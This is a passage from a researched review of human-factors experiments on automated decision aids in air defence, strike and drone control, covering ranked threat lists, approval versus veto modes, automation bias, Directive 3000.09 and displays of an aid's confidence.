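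The test provides little evidence about the effect of ranked lists. The researchers lacked the resources to measure each window's effect, and officers using the prototype spent most of their time looking at the track summary, the track profile and the response manager. The priority list may have guided them to the right track, but the altitude history alone could have produced much of the benefit. The officers also had only two practice missions with the prototype, and more experience might have increased its effect or led them to rely on it too much.

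The test also did not measure how often teams fired at friendly or neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues say that the basis for assessment makes such mistakes less likely, but their evidence is that officers rated it highly for avoiding them. Officers valued it mainly when the data were conflicting or ambiguous and they had time to read it. A crew with a wrong label and only twenty seconds to decide would especially need the list of evidence but have little time to read it.

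Officers asked for a way to override the computer's priorities. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the way officers seemed to reason in steps, reaching an intermediate conclusion, such as a track's priority, and then interpreting further data in light of it. If so, a wrong rank wastes time on the wrong aircraft and also affects how the officer interprets later data. The F-14 label on the Vincennes seems to have had this second effect.

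### When the screen offers a menu of responses

St. John (1998) tested the response manager in a separate experiment, reported in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*. He showed 16 naval officers the same eight printed situations with three different menus. Five situations involved aircraft that were probably commercial, and three involved probable enemies. The officers had 15 seconds for each, and the instructions said that the menu contained only suggestions. The officers tended to order the actions the menu offered, but they did not rate the threat any differently.

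The full menu ranged from monitoring the aircraft to engaging it. A tailored menu for probable airliners and helicopters kept only the five mildest actions, and one for probable enemies left those five out. A third version showed every action but marked the suitable ones in colour. The menu made a clear difference only for probable commercial aircraft, where officers seem to have given milder orders with the tailored menu than with the full one. In an earlier experiment, St. John and a colleague found an effect for enemy aircraft too.

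Officers gave similar orders with the colour-coded menu and the full menu, so marking the suitable actions influenced them much less than removing the others. If the same is true of threat lists, the choice of which tracks to leave off the screen may matter more than the order of those that remain. The experiment did not test this, since the officers chose between actions against one aircraft, not between aircraft.

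The tailored menus also show how a label can act as a recommendation, because the identity assigned to an aircraft determined which actions the menu offered. When the identity was right, the short menu kept officers from provoking an airliner. St. John did not test wrong identities, but if someone had mistaken an airliner for an enemy, the menu would have lacked the mild actions that could have resolved the doubt.

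### Dimming the less threatening tracks

A console can use threat scores without showing a list. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) describes an algorithm that continuously rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones, while keeping them on the map. In a realistic simulation, 27 experienced Navy users watched a crowded airspace and took defensive action against significant threats.

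Dimming improved the timeliness of users' responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with an ordinary display. The benefit was greatest for threats near the edges of the screen, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users considered threatening, and they checked some of the algorithm's assessments for themselves. This is the best evidence that a computed ranking can draw users' attention to threats sooner without replacing their judgement.

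The design may partly explain the good result. In the example, tracks 417 and 418 would both stay bright and track 422 would be dimmed, so the display would not show which of the top two is the greater threat. Users can also check a dimmed aircraft, because its position and surroundings are still visible. However, experienced users may check more in a simulation, where they know researchers are testing an algorithm, than during a long night watch.

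Dimming moves the false precision to the cut-off. If the computer dims everything below 0.5, a track at 0.49 looks the same as one at 0.05, and a track whose score hovers around 0.5 will keep brightening and fading. The right cut-off isn't obvious, because a low one leaves the display nearly as cluttered as before, while a high one dims more aircraft that might matter. An experiment that accompanied Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* compared two cut-offs for an interface of this kind.

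### Missed threats and neglected entries

The strongest argument for ranking is that people miss things on a crowded screen without it. In simplified air-warfare experiments, students often failed to notice when an aircraft turned towards them or sped up, particularly after an interruption, and did much better when the computer marked the changes. The highly experienced teams that Morrison and colleagues tested also found critical tracks earlier with a decision aid.

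The main argument against ranking threats is that operators may neglect whatever the computer ranks low. The students in Skitka's flight experiment often missed events that their aid failed to announce. A dangerous track near the bottom of a list is a similar case, since its low rank implies that it can wait. St John and colleagues found no sign that dimming some aircraft on the display changed which ones experienced users judged to be threats, so the danger may be smaller when users know the work well. The experiments also differ in that Skitka's aid gave no sign of the missed events, while the dimmed aircraft were still in view.

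A capable enemy can exploit the cues used to rank threats. One officer told Rummel that a lone attacker would try to look harmless for as long as possible, while an aircraft that only wanted to harass the ship would try to look dangerous. Ranking by speed, heading and closest approach would put the harassing aircraft first. An attacker who knew the formula could fly a slow, indirect course to stay near the bottom of the list until late in the approach. The same ranking could also put an airliner near the top if its route passed over the ship.

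Officers can reduce the risk through their own habits. One of Rummel's officers said he would skip the top line, since he would already be dealing with that track, and use the list to see whom to worry about next. Designers can help too. In one experiment, 25 military students performed significantly better on a simulated intelligence task when a tool followed their gaze and highlighted important changes they had not looked at. Applied to a threat list, the same idea would draw attention to tracks nobody had examined, whatever their rank.

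For a crew with more hostile tracks than it can follow, a ranked list that is sometimes wrong is probably better than no list. The shootings of 2003 happened when there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, and often only one track was at issue. Ranking a single track doesn't help the operator, who has to decide whether it belongs on the list at all.

### Threat scores from neural networks

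More recently, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) propose a neural network to calculate the threat value in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*. Such a network also takes cues as inputs and produces a score, but it learns its weights from examples and combines the cues in layers, so the effect of speed may depend on both altitude and heading.

A network could fix a weakness of the weighted sum. In the invented formula, a short time to the airfield adds the same amount whether or not the aircraft is on an airway and descending at the usual rate for a landing. A network can learn to consider these facts together. But it can learn only what its examples contain, and real attacks are rare. If officers supplied the scores in the examples, the network would also learn their habits, including any tendency to assume the worst.

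Hidden criteria are a bigger problem with a neural network. An officer could learn Patriot's sorting rule in a minute and could at least read the weights in a formula, but a network's thousands of weights would mean nothing to a reader, so the console would have to explain the ranking separately. It could show how little would have to change to alter the order, for example "417 first; second if 418's heading is 2° off" (invented wording). A computer can work this out for any scoring method by changing the inputs slightly and recalculating the list, which would also show which ranks are effectively tied.

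Some engineers see automated ranking mainly as a way to save time. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) simulated the steps from detecting a missile to assessing the result. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them under moderate stress, and the process was fully automated under high stress. The team identified the timing of human decisions as a subject for further work. An operator who accepts the top entry needs a few seconds, while one who opens the evidence behind it needs many more, so whether human control looks feasible in such a simulation can depend on which behaviour the modellers assume.

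## One option or several, approve or veto: experiments in simulated strike and drone control

An operator who doubts the top entry in a ranked threat list can look at the next one. If the console shows only one target and a button to accept it, the operator has to think of an alternative without help. Designers have to choose how many options to show and what the system does if the operator presses nothing. Researchers have studied both choices in simulated missile strikes, flight planning and drone missions, mostly with small groups of students or pilots.

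### Ranked options and unranked facts

In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman gave 18 people a targeting task with a map of enemy and friendly units. Participants decided which enemy unit was most dangerous and which friendly unit should engage it. They worked either alone or with one of four aids. The simplest aid listed the possible pairings and the facts about each, without ranking them. The other three ranked the pairings and showed, respectively, the whole ranking, the best three and only the best one. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

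People decided faster with an aid than alone when the aid was right. In the 80% condition, the aid's errors reduced accuracy more with each of the three ranked forms than with the unranked facts. In the 60% condition, errors reduced accuracy with the unranked facts too, presumably because someone who reasons correctly from a false distance will still choose the wrong unit.

A full ranking therefore did not protect people as well as an unranked list. It shows the operator every alternative, but one is already ranked first, and choosing any other means disagreeing with the computer. The ranked forms did more harm when they were wrong, even though an aid that fails one time in five gives people plenty of reason to check it. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee full reliability to offer information, or tools for inspecting the raw data, instead of decisions. Sarter and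 Schroeder had reached much the same conclusion from their icing experiment.

### Choosing a missile to redirect

The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that the US Navy fires at land targets. Engineers designing a version that operators could redirect in flight expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If an enemy air-defence launcher suddenly began transmitting, an operator would have to choose a missile to send at it within minutes. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the computer should recommend which missile to send.

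Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and could take part in the experiment only if they passed a quiz on the display. The display was a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets along the top. The number in a cell gave the time left to send that missile to that target. In one of two trials, the students also saw a circle beside each of the three missiles that could reach the new target. The circle was black for the best fit, white for a poor fit, and a shade of gray for anything in between. The computer based the fit on time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could fly in circles while it waited.

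The recommendation was wrong for half the students. They had intelligence information that pointed to a different missile, and the computer's formula could not take it into account.

Students decided significantly faster with the circles. The circles made no significant difference to the number of correct answers overall (p = 0.222), but among students who had them, those given a wrong recommendation made significantly more errors than those given a right one (p = 0.024). Students given a wrong recommendation also took no longer to decide, so its conflict with the intelligence does not seem to have slowed them down.

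Cummings and Guerlain treat this as a sign of automation bias, which is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it. The students with the wrong recommendation had an extra piece of information to weigh, so their problem may have been harder whatever the computer advised. A fairer test would have compared them with students who were given the same intelligence but no circles. They also used the McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same person, although each student apparently saw only a right or a wrong recommendation.

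The shaded circles are more informative than a plain rank because they show whether the second missile is nearly as good as the first. Such shading would solve the problem of near-ties on a threat list, but it did not prevent these students' errors, because it came from the same formula that had left out the intelligence. To correct the recommendation, a student had to know what the formula left out and work out how much it mattered.

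After the experiment, Cummings and Guerlain left recommendations out of the next prototype. The computer would still find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the operator would choose among them. Doing that search by hand would overwhelm a person dealing with 128 missiles. They planned to reconsider recommendations after seeing how people used the prototype. However, the operator would never see a missile that the computer wrongly ruled out. In St. John's experiment with naval officers, removing actions from a menu influenced people more than marking the recommended ones.

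### A route proposed too early

The timing of a recommendation also matters. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather, using three versions of a computer tool. In the first, pilots sketched a route and the computer worked out its consequences, such as fuel use. In the second, they could also set limits, for example on turbulence, and ask for a route within them. In the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as the problem arose, although pilots could still use the other tools.

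In one scenario, the software's route was poor because it ignored the uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received it at the start were more likely to settle on a poor plan than pilots who had begun with their own route. The first group had the same map and could have sketched a better route, but they seem to have judged the weather with the software's route already in mind. Morrison and colleagues noticed something similar in naval officers, who interpreted new data in light of earlier conclusions.

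Cummings and Guerlain cite the experiment as evidence that putting a person in the loop doesn't ensure a better solution. The experiment also supports asking people for their own assessment first. An air-defence console could collect part of that assessment before time runs short, for instance by asking the operator whether a distant new track looks like an aircraft or a missile.

### Approving a proposal without noticing its flaws

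The default response is harder to study than the number of options, because people behave differently when they know that an action will go ahead unless they stop it. The safety of approval mode depends on whether the operator notices errors in the proposal, although it looks like the safer choice for a weapon.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals. A made-up example is an order to reach a low altitude by a certain point at a speed that makes this impossible. In others, the instruction was sound, but the aircraft's computer proposed an unsuitable way to carry it out.

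In the experiment described in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, the pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not refuse or change what the computer proposed. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the computer would carry out the instruction. They were qualified pilots on a familiar aircraft, so lack of training in the basic task doesn't explain the result. The experiment did not test veto mode, however, so it shows how approval can fail but not whether veto would work better or worse.

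Olson (2001) offers an explanation in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look at the instruments that should confirm what they expect instead of scanning all of them. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for a descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed but doesn't notice that the limits are gone.

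An operator who receives the message "ENGAGE 417?" could make the same mistake by checking only that track 417 is where it should be and that an interceptor can reach it. Both checks would pass even if the computer had changed the track's label from aircraft to missile ten seconds earlier. To catch that error, the operator would have to look for a change the message doesn't show.

In a simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. An approval prompt could prevent some of these misses by listing what will change and what has changed since the last prompt, although a long list would be as easy to skip as a cluttered page.

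### Drone operators in approval and veto modes

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the modes directly. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, which they controlled by hand, in approval mode or in veto mode. The computer's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the others. The researchers did not tell participants which version they had, and measured how many of the wrong suggestions participants caught.

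In one study, approval mode had clear advantages over manual control and veto mode on some measures of performance. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that it also produced the best situation awareness, but that a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference between the modes. They add that neither study separated the tasks a computer can perform, which include flying the drone, choosing its route and managing its weapons. Each task can have a different default. If a single setting covers all three, a better score in approval mode doesn't show which approvals helped.

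Their own experiment varied only how the mission and the weapons were managed. Twelve people, including students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. There were four groups of three. One group saw a table of times and targets, and another saw the same information as a coloured timeline. For a third group, the computer also highlighted periods when the operator would be overloaded and suggested moving a strike to reduce the workload. In all three groups, operators armed and fired the weapons themselves.

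The fourth group worked in veto mode. The computer armed and fired each drone's weapon when the drone was at its assigned target within the permitted time, unless the operator canceled the action. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so if the 30 seconds were on the simulated clock, the operator had at most seven or eight real seconds to cancel.

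During the mission, headquarters sometimes cancelled a target and announced this in a chat window. An operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy a target that was no longer on the list. This resembles a common military problem, in which an order becomes outdated before someone carries it out. The veto box was beside the timeline, in a different part of the screen from the chat window.

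Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in sessions with many changes of plan. The veto group and the group with the plain table made more of these errors than the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless conclude that the veto group showed evidence of automation bias. Their data support this only weakly, because the plain-table group, which had the least automation, also made more errors. The computer did not fire for that group, so its operators could not have made these errors by deferring to it. With three people per group and two or three cancelled targets in each session, the experiment could have missed a large difference.

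The veto group scored best on the situation awareness questions about what was currently happening, although the difference between groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). Its members had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch the screens, but they did no better on the cancelled targets. Perhaps they did not use the spare time to check because nothing on the screen prompted them to compare the next strike with the chat messages.

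Cummings and Mitchell also report that the group with suggestions had the worst scores when plans changed often. Its members kept asking to delay strikes that the computer had marked as future problems. Each suggestion fixed one conflict without regard to the rest of the schedule, so accepting it could create another conflict later. Predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less certain than those for the next five, but the display shaded them the same way. Busy operators treated them as equally likely.

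They contrast this poor result with the success of approval mode in the earlier drone study. The comparison is loose, because the computer's suggestions in their experiment concerned the timetable, and operators never received a proposal to fire that they could simply approve. A version in which the computer displayed "FIRE?" and waited for approval would have been a better test. They recommend against veto mode where a mistake would be as serious as the wrongful release of a weapon, but think it may suit reconnaissance. That seems sensible, though it rests more on how serious a mistake would be than on their count of errors.

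### Why approval becomes a reflex

An operator can usually accept a proposal with one keystroke, but refusing it requires searching for contrary evidence, finding a reason that will satisfy a superior, and often deciding what to do instead. The operator has to do all this in the time left, without knowing at the start whether the search will find anything.

Suppose an operator receives 60 proposals in a shift, one in 50 is wrong, and a proper check takes 40 seconds. Checking every proposal would take 40 minutes and catch about one error, while accepting each one in two seconds would take two minutes in total. An operator with other work to do will soon find that checks almost never change the outcome, and will probably shorten or skip them. That is reasonable for most kinds of work, but it becomes dangerous when the one wrong proposal is to fire at a friendly aircraft, because the operator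 formed the habit on the 59 correct ones.

Experience may not correct the habit, since people don't always find out that a proposal was wrong. In an office, a wrong approval tends to lead to a complaint, but when the battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, its screens showed a destroyed ballistic missile.

The decision ladder, the diagram that Cummings and Guerlain use, represents automation as a shortcut. Going up the ladder, a person notices a problem, gathers data and works out the options. At the top, the person weighs the options, and on the way down, plans and carries out the action. Full automation cuts across the bottom of the ladder, so the computer makes the whole decision. A recommendation lets the operator skip only some of the steps. The computer has gone through those steps, but the operator may not know what they would have shown, and then has less to compare the recommendation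 with when deciding whether to confirm it.

One remedy is to make operators answerable for their decisions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that used a simulated flight task. People who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong directives and did better overall than those who did not. Cummings warns that computers can weaken this sense of responsibility, because people may hand it over to the machine as they do to other members of a group. She calls such an interface a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause.

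Her evidence for the buffer is indirect and comes mainly from Milgram's obedience experiments. By her account, 70% of people refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, and 35% refused when that person was out of sight. A missile crew never sees the people in the aircraft, so the experiments don't help a designer choose between approval and veto. They do suggest that showing what the track might be, such as an airliner on a known route, could affect how carefully people approve.

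Accountability requirements can also discourage operators from refusing recommendations. If a console requires a written reason only for refusals, refusing becomes even more work than accepting. A designer could offset this by also requiring reasons for some randomly chosen acceptances, and by making the refusal key as easy to reach as the acceptance key. In a missile engagement, operators would have to give their reasons afterwards.

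### What the default changes

The default matters only when the operator hasn't decided by the deadline. Suppose operators respond to proposals to fire as follows (all numbers are invented).

| What the operator has done by the deadline | Of 100 right proposals | Of 100 wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without checking | 50 | 50 |
| Checked and decided correctly | 30 | 10 |
| Not yet decided | 20 | 40 |
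| **Launches in approval mode** | 80 | 50 |
| **Launches in veto mode** | 100 | 90 |

Veto mode adds 20 launches for every 100 correct proposals and 40 launches at friendly aircraft for every 100 wrong ones. These are the cases the operator leaves undecided. Which mode is better depends on how often the proposals are right. In the illustration for Iraq, about 68 of every 100 ballistic missile labels were right and 32 wrong, so veto mode would add 0.20 × 68 = 13.6 correct launches and 0.40 × 32 = 12.8 wrong ones. A commander who thought shooting down a friendly aircraft was even slightly worse than letting a missile through would choose approval mode. In the imagined war with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, nearly every label is right and veto mode is clearly better.

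The example assumes that operators hesitate more over wrong proposals than over right ones. If they hesitated equally, veto mode would add about twice as many correct launches as wrong ones in Iraq, and the commander would need to think a friendly loss more than twice as bad before choosing approval. Under this assumption, hesitation is evidence that a proposal may be wrong, but veto mode ignores it. An operator who has opened the track's data or sent another IFF query is probably in doubt, so the system could pause the countdown for a few seconds when the time to last launch allows.

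A longer countdown also leaves fewer people undecided, but only if they use the extra time to check. The veto group in the drone experiment had some spare time but seems not to have used it to check.

A veto also has to work when someone tries to use it. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. Olson describes how the pilots pushed the controls to keep descending while the autopilot adjusted the tail to climb. They did not understand what was opposing them, and the autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. An operator who wants to stop a launch likewise needs to know which action stops it and whether the computer will then propose the same track again.

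### Directive 3000.09 and the operator's default

The main American policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending that summer. The requirements below are from the 2023 version.

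The directive's central rule, as The Cove quotes it, is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department left "appropriate" open so that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate a weapon must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

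The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them feedback on the system's status, and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console that hides its mode would break the second rule. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003, before the directive existed, might have benefited from such feedback.

None of these rules requires a particular default, but the directive does define the two modes differently. Approval mode falls under semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Veto mode falls under operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets themselves while a person can step in and stop them. Autonomous weapons normally need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised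 weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot's automatic mode fits that description, so the review would not apply to the kind of system in which the default has mattered most.

The directive comes closest to setting a default for drones. If a drone with a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, the weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself, so a lack of response caused by a broken link must not count as consent. There is no similar rule for when a connected operator does not respond because they are busy, confused or still reading.

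According to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. A button that cancels a launch could technically meet this requirement even if the countdown is too short for an operator to notice a reason to press it. Approval mode has a similar problem, because a target that an operator accepted by reflex still counts as one the operator selected.

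CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring its recommendations under the directive even when a person approves the strike. Just Security prefers to keep the existing framework and tighten its definitions. AGORA's summary lists testing and evaluation among the directive's requirements, and under either approach the department could use those tests to measure how many wrong recommendations operators stop in the time they have. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper took a similar measurement with drone operators in 2002.

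## Showing how reliable an identification aid is

A label alone gives an operator no reason to check one track more carefully than another. Designers can add a confidence cue by giving one figure for the whole aid, such as "right 90% of the time", in training or on the console, or by showing a separate figure on the console with each label. Operators can learn from one overall figure how far to trust the aid in general, but that figure is the same for correct and mistaken labels, as was the word "Verify" in Skitka's second experiment. A separate figure for each label could help operators tell them apart, if the software can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

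### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared the two kinds of cue using in-flight icing, which Sarter had earlier studied with Schroeder. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle icing. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

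The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Each group had only 15 pilots, so the true benefit may be smaller than McGuirl and Sarter measured.

Part of the benefit may have come from pilots reversing poor first decisions, which air defence crews often can't do after launching a missile.

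Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, point out another limit. Many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported that they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, so they rejected low-confidence advice even when it was right. If such advice is right 60% of the time, someone who always does the opposite will be wrong 60% of the time. These pilots treated low confidence as a reason to reject the advice instead of a reason to look at the evidence.

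### Sensitivity and response bias

A cue can change decisions in two quite different ways, and psychologists use a pair of measures to separate them. Sensitivity is how well people distinguish right advice from wrong advice. Response bias is their general inclination to accept or refuse it. Both come from the two rates used earlier, the share of right advice that people accept (*H*) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (*F*):

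sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* means they lean towards refusing it. Three invented crews show the difference.

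| Crew | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 80% | 17% | 1.80 | 0.06 |
| C | 90% | 17% | 2.24 | −0.16 |

Crew B accepts fewer wrong recommendations than crew A, but only because it accepts fewer recommendations of every kind. It is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Crew C is better at this, since it rejects more wrong recommendations than crew A while accepting just as many right ones. A confidence cue that made crew A behave like crew B would make it more cautious, which might help when many friendly aircraft are nearby but be dangerous in a heavy missile attack. A cue that made crew A behave like crew C would help in both situations.

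### Rifle aids that answer "friend" or "unknown"

In one kind of combat identification system for infantry, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid shows either "friend" or "unknown". A "friend" result requires a working transponder on the target, so it should rarely be wrong. An "unknown" target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, as could an aircraft that doesn't reply to an IFF query.

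How readily a soldier should fire at an "unknown" depends on who the unknowns usually are, and on the cost of each mistake. If the soldier's own view of the target is the only other evidence, he should fire when that view is at least this many times likelier for an enemy than for a friend:

required strength of evidence = (friends ÷ enemies among unknowns) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

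| Share of "unknown" targets that are enemies | Both mistakes equally bad | Shooting a friend ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 6.7 |

The numbers are invented. A value near 1 means the soldier should rely on his own eyesight, and a value of 6.7 means he needs to clearly see something that marks the target as an enemy. A soldier who doesn't know whether the first or the second row applies can't set his response bias correctly, however good his eyesight.

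Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) examined whether people should be told how reliable the aid is, and Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) examined how a display should show it. They used response bias to measure reliance, because a person who relies on an "unknown" answer becomes readier to shoot when it appears. Bryant (2009) summarises three experiments in a simulated combat setting in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of the Canadian defence project that supported this research. People's trust in the aid did not necessarily match its reliability, but their use of it followed their trust. This is the best argument for disclosing reliability, since people who misjudge it will use the aid wrongly.

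The third experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Sensitivity increased when the display used a graphic that degraded as reliability fell. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display element showed both the identity and its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

Combining the two pieces of information mostly affected how much people relied on the aid, while the degrading graphic helped them distinguish friends from enemies. On an air-defence console, the first result is a reason to build the cue into the track's symbol instead of putting it in a side panel, where the Vincennes's crew had to look for altitude. But Bryant calls the project's experiments preliminary. Also, a rifleman can see his target, whereas a missile crew's further evidence is more figures from the same radar. If the graphic worked by making people look harder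 at the target, it would help a missile crew less.

### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident

The largest of these experiments, by Tatasciore and colleagues, had less encouraging results. In it, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles should carry out a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle, and the students had up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The aid was right on 75% of 200 missions, and after each one the students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

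About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had taught them that these words meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the aid was right at those rates.

| What the student saw | Share of advice that was right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence cue | 75% | 88% | 27% | −0.31 |
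| "Somewhat confident" | 60% | 87% | 26% | −0.23 |
| "Highly confident" | 90% | 91% | 36% | −0.53 |

The students used the cue. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more advice of both kinds, decided faster and reported less workload. But over all missions the cue made no difference to any outcome. Sensitivity was 1.98 with the cue and 1.99 without it. The cue shifted response bias back and forth from one mission to the next, and the gains on one kind of mission cancelled the losses on the other.

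The cue could also have helped only a little, even if students had used it perfectly. Under the standard bell-curve model, someone with a sensitivity of 1.8 who counts both kinds of mistake equally can be right on at most 85.4% of missions without the cue and 87.2% with it. "Somewhat confident" advice was still right more often than not, so the cue alone seldom gave a student enough reason to overturn it. A cue can help much more when some labels have a 95% chance of being right and others a 20% chance, provided the software can tell which are which.

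Of every 50 recommendations in the highly confident missions, the students refused about four of the 45 correct ones and caught about three of the five wrong ones. They would have scored 90% instead of about 88% by accepting everything, so blind acceptance would have been slightly better for choosing vehicles. If the aid were proposing to fire at aircraft, catching those three errors would matter far more than delaying or refusing four launches against real threats, at least when real threats are rare.

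Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the aid's reasoning the students could see. In half the missions, bar graphs showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If it had overlooked a condition, the symbol for it was missing from the graph. The graphs raised sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15, and students decided about a second faster. Nearly all of the gain came from students accepting right advice more often, up from about 86% to 91%. Their acceptance of wrong advice hardly changed, from 28% to 27%. The graphs reassured students who might have refused good advice. But they rarely helped students catch bad advice, which was the problem in the shootings of 2003, even though the error was visible in the graphs.

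Earlier findings are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which alarms with several levels, such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than alarms with two. They also cite two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots with the help of an aid. The aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped people use it better.

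### Doubt on an air-defence screen

Some of the evidence concerns how the cue looks on a display like an air-defence operator's. Finger and Bisantz (2002) found that degraded or blended icons improved performance on a radar identification task, according to *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014). Degraded graphics had much the same effect in the rifle experiments. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, concludes that moving or animated displays of uncertainty generally helped decisions less than still ones. In one target identification task, people shown a symbol for the degree of uncertainty did worse when it came with a written note of confidence. The reviewers suggest that this was too much information.

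On a Patriot or Aegis screen, a broken or faded outline around a track's symbol would therefore be a better first choice than a percentage beside it. Fading would need care, because designers have also used dimming to mark less threatening tracks. An operator could easily confuse the two meanings and assume that a track is harmless when its classification as a ballistic missile is only uncertain.

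*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) uses an air defence setting because expert operators have only a few minutes to judge an object's identity from uncertain sensor data, and a late decision can be as serious as a wrong one. Operators who see that an identification is uncertain must still decide which way to err. Suppose that a console marks the label "hostile" on a track as 60% certain. A Patriot crew under "weapons tight" might treat the track as unknown and hold fire. A ship's crew taught to assume the worst when time is short might raise the track's threat rating, because a 60% chance of an attack is alarming. The same cue could make one crew slower to fire and the other quicker, without necessarily making either better at identifying aircraft.

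In one combat identification experiment without an aid, people distinguished friends from enemies equally well when visual cues were uncertain, but they changed how much evidence they required before treating a target as an enemy. They seem to have required slightly less when the cues for enemies were uncertain, and much more when the cues for friends were.

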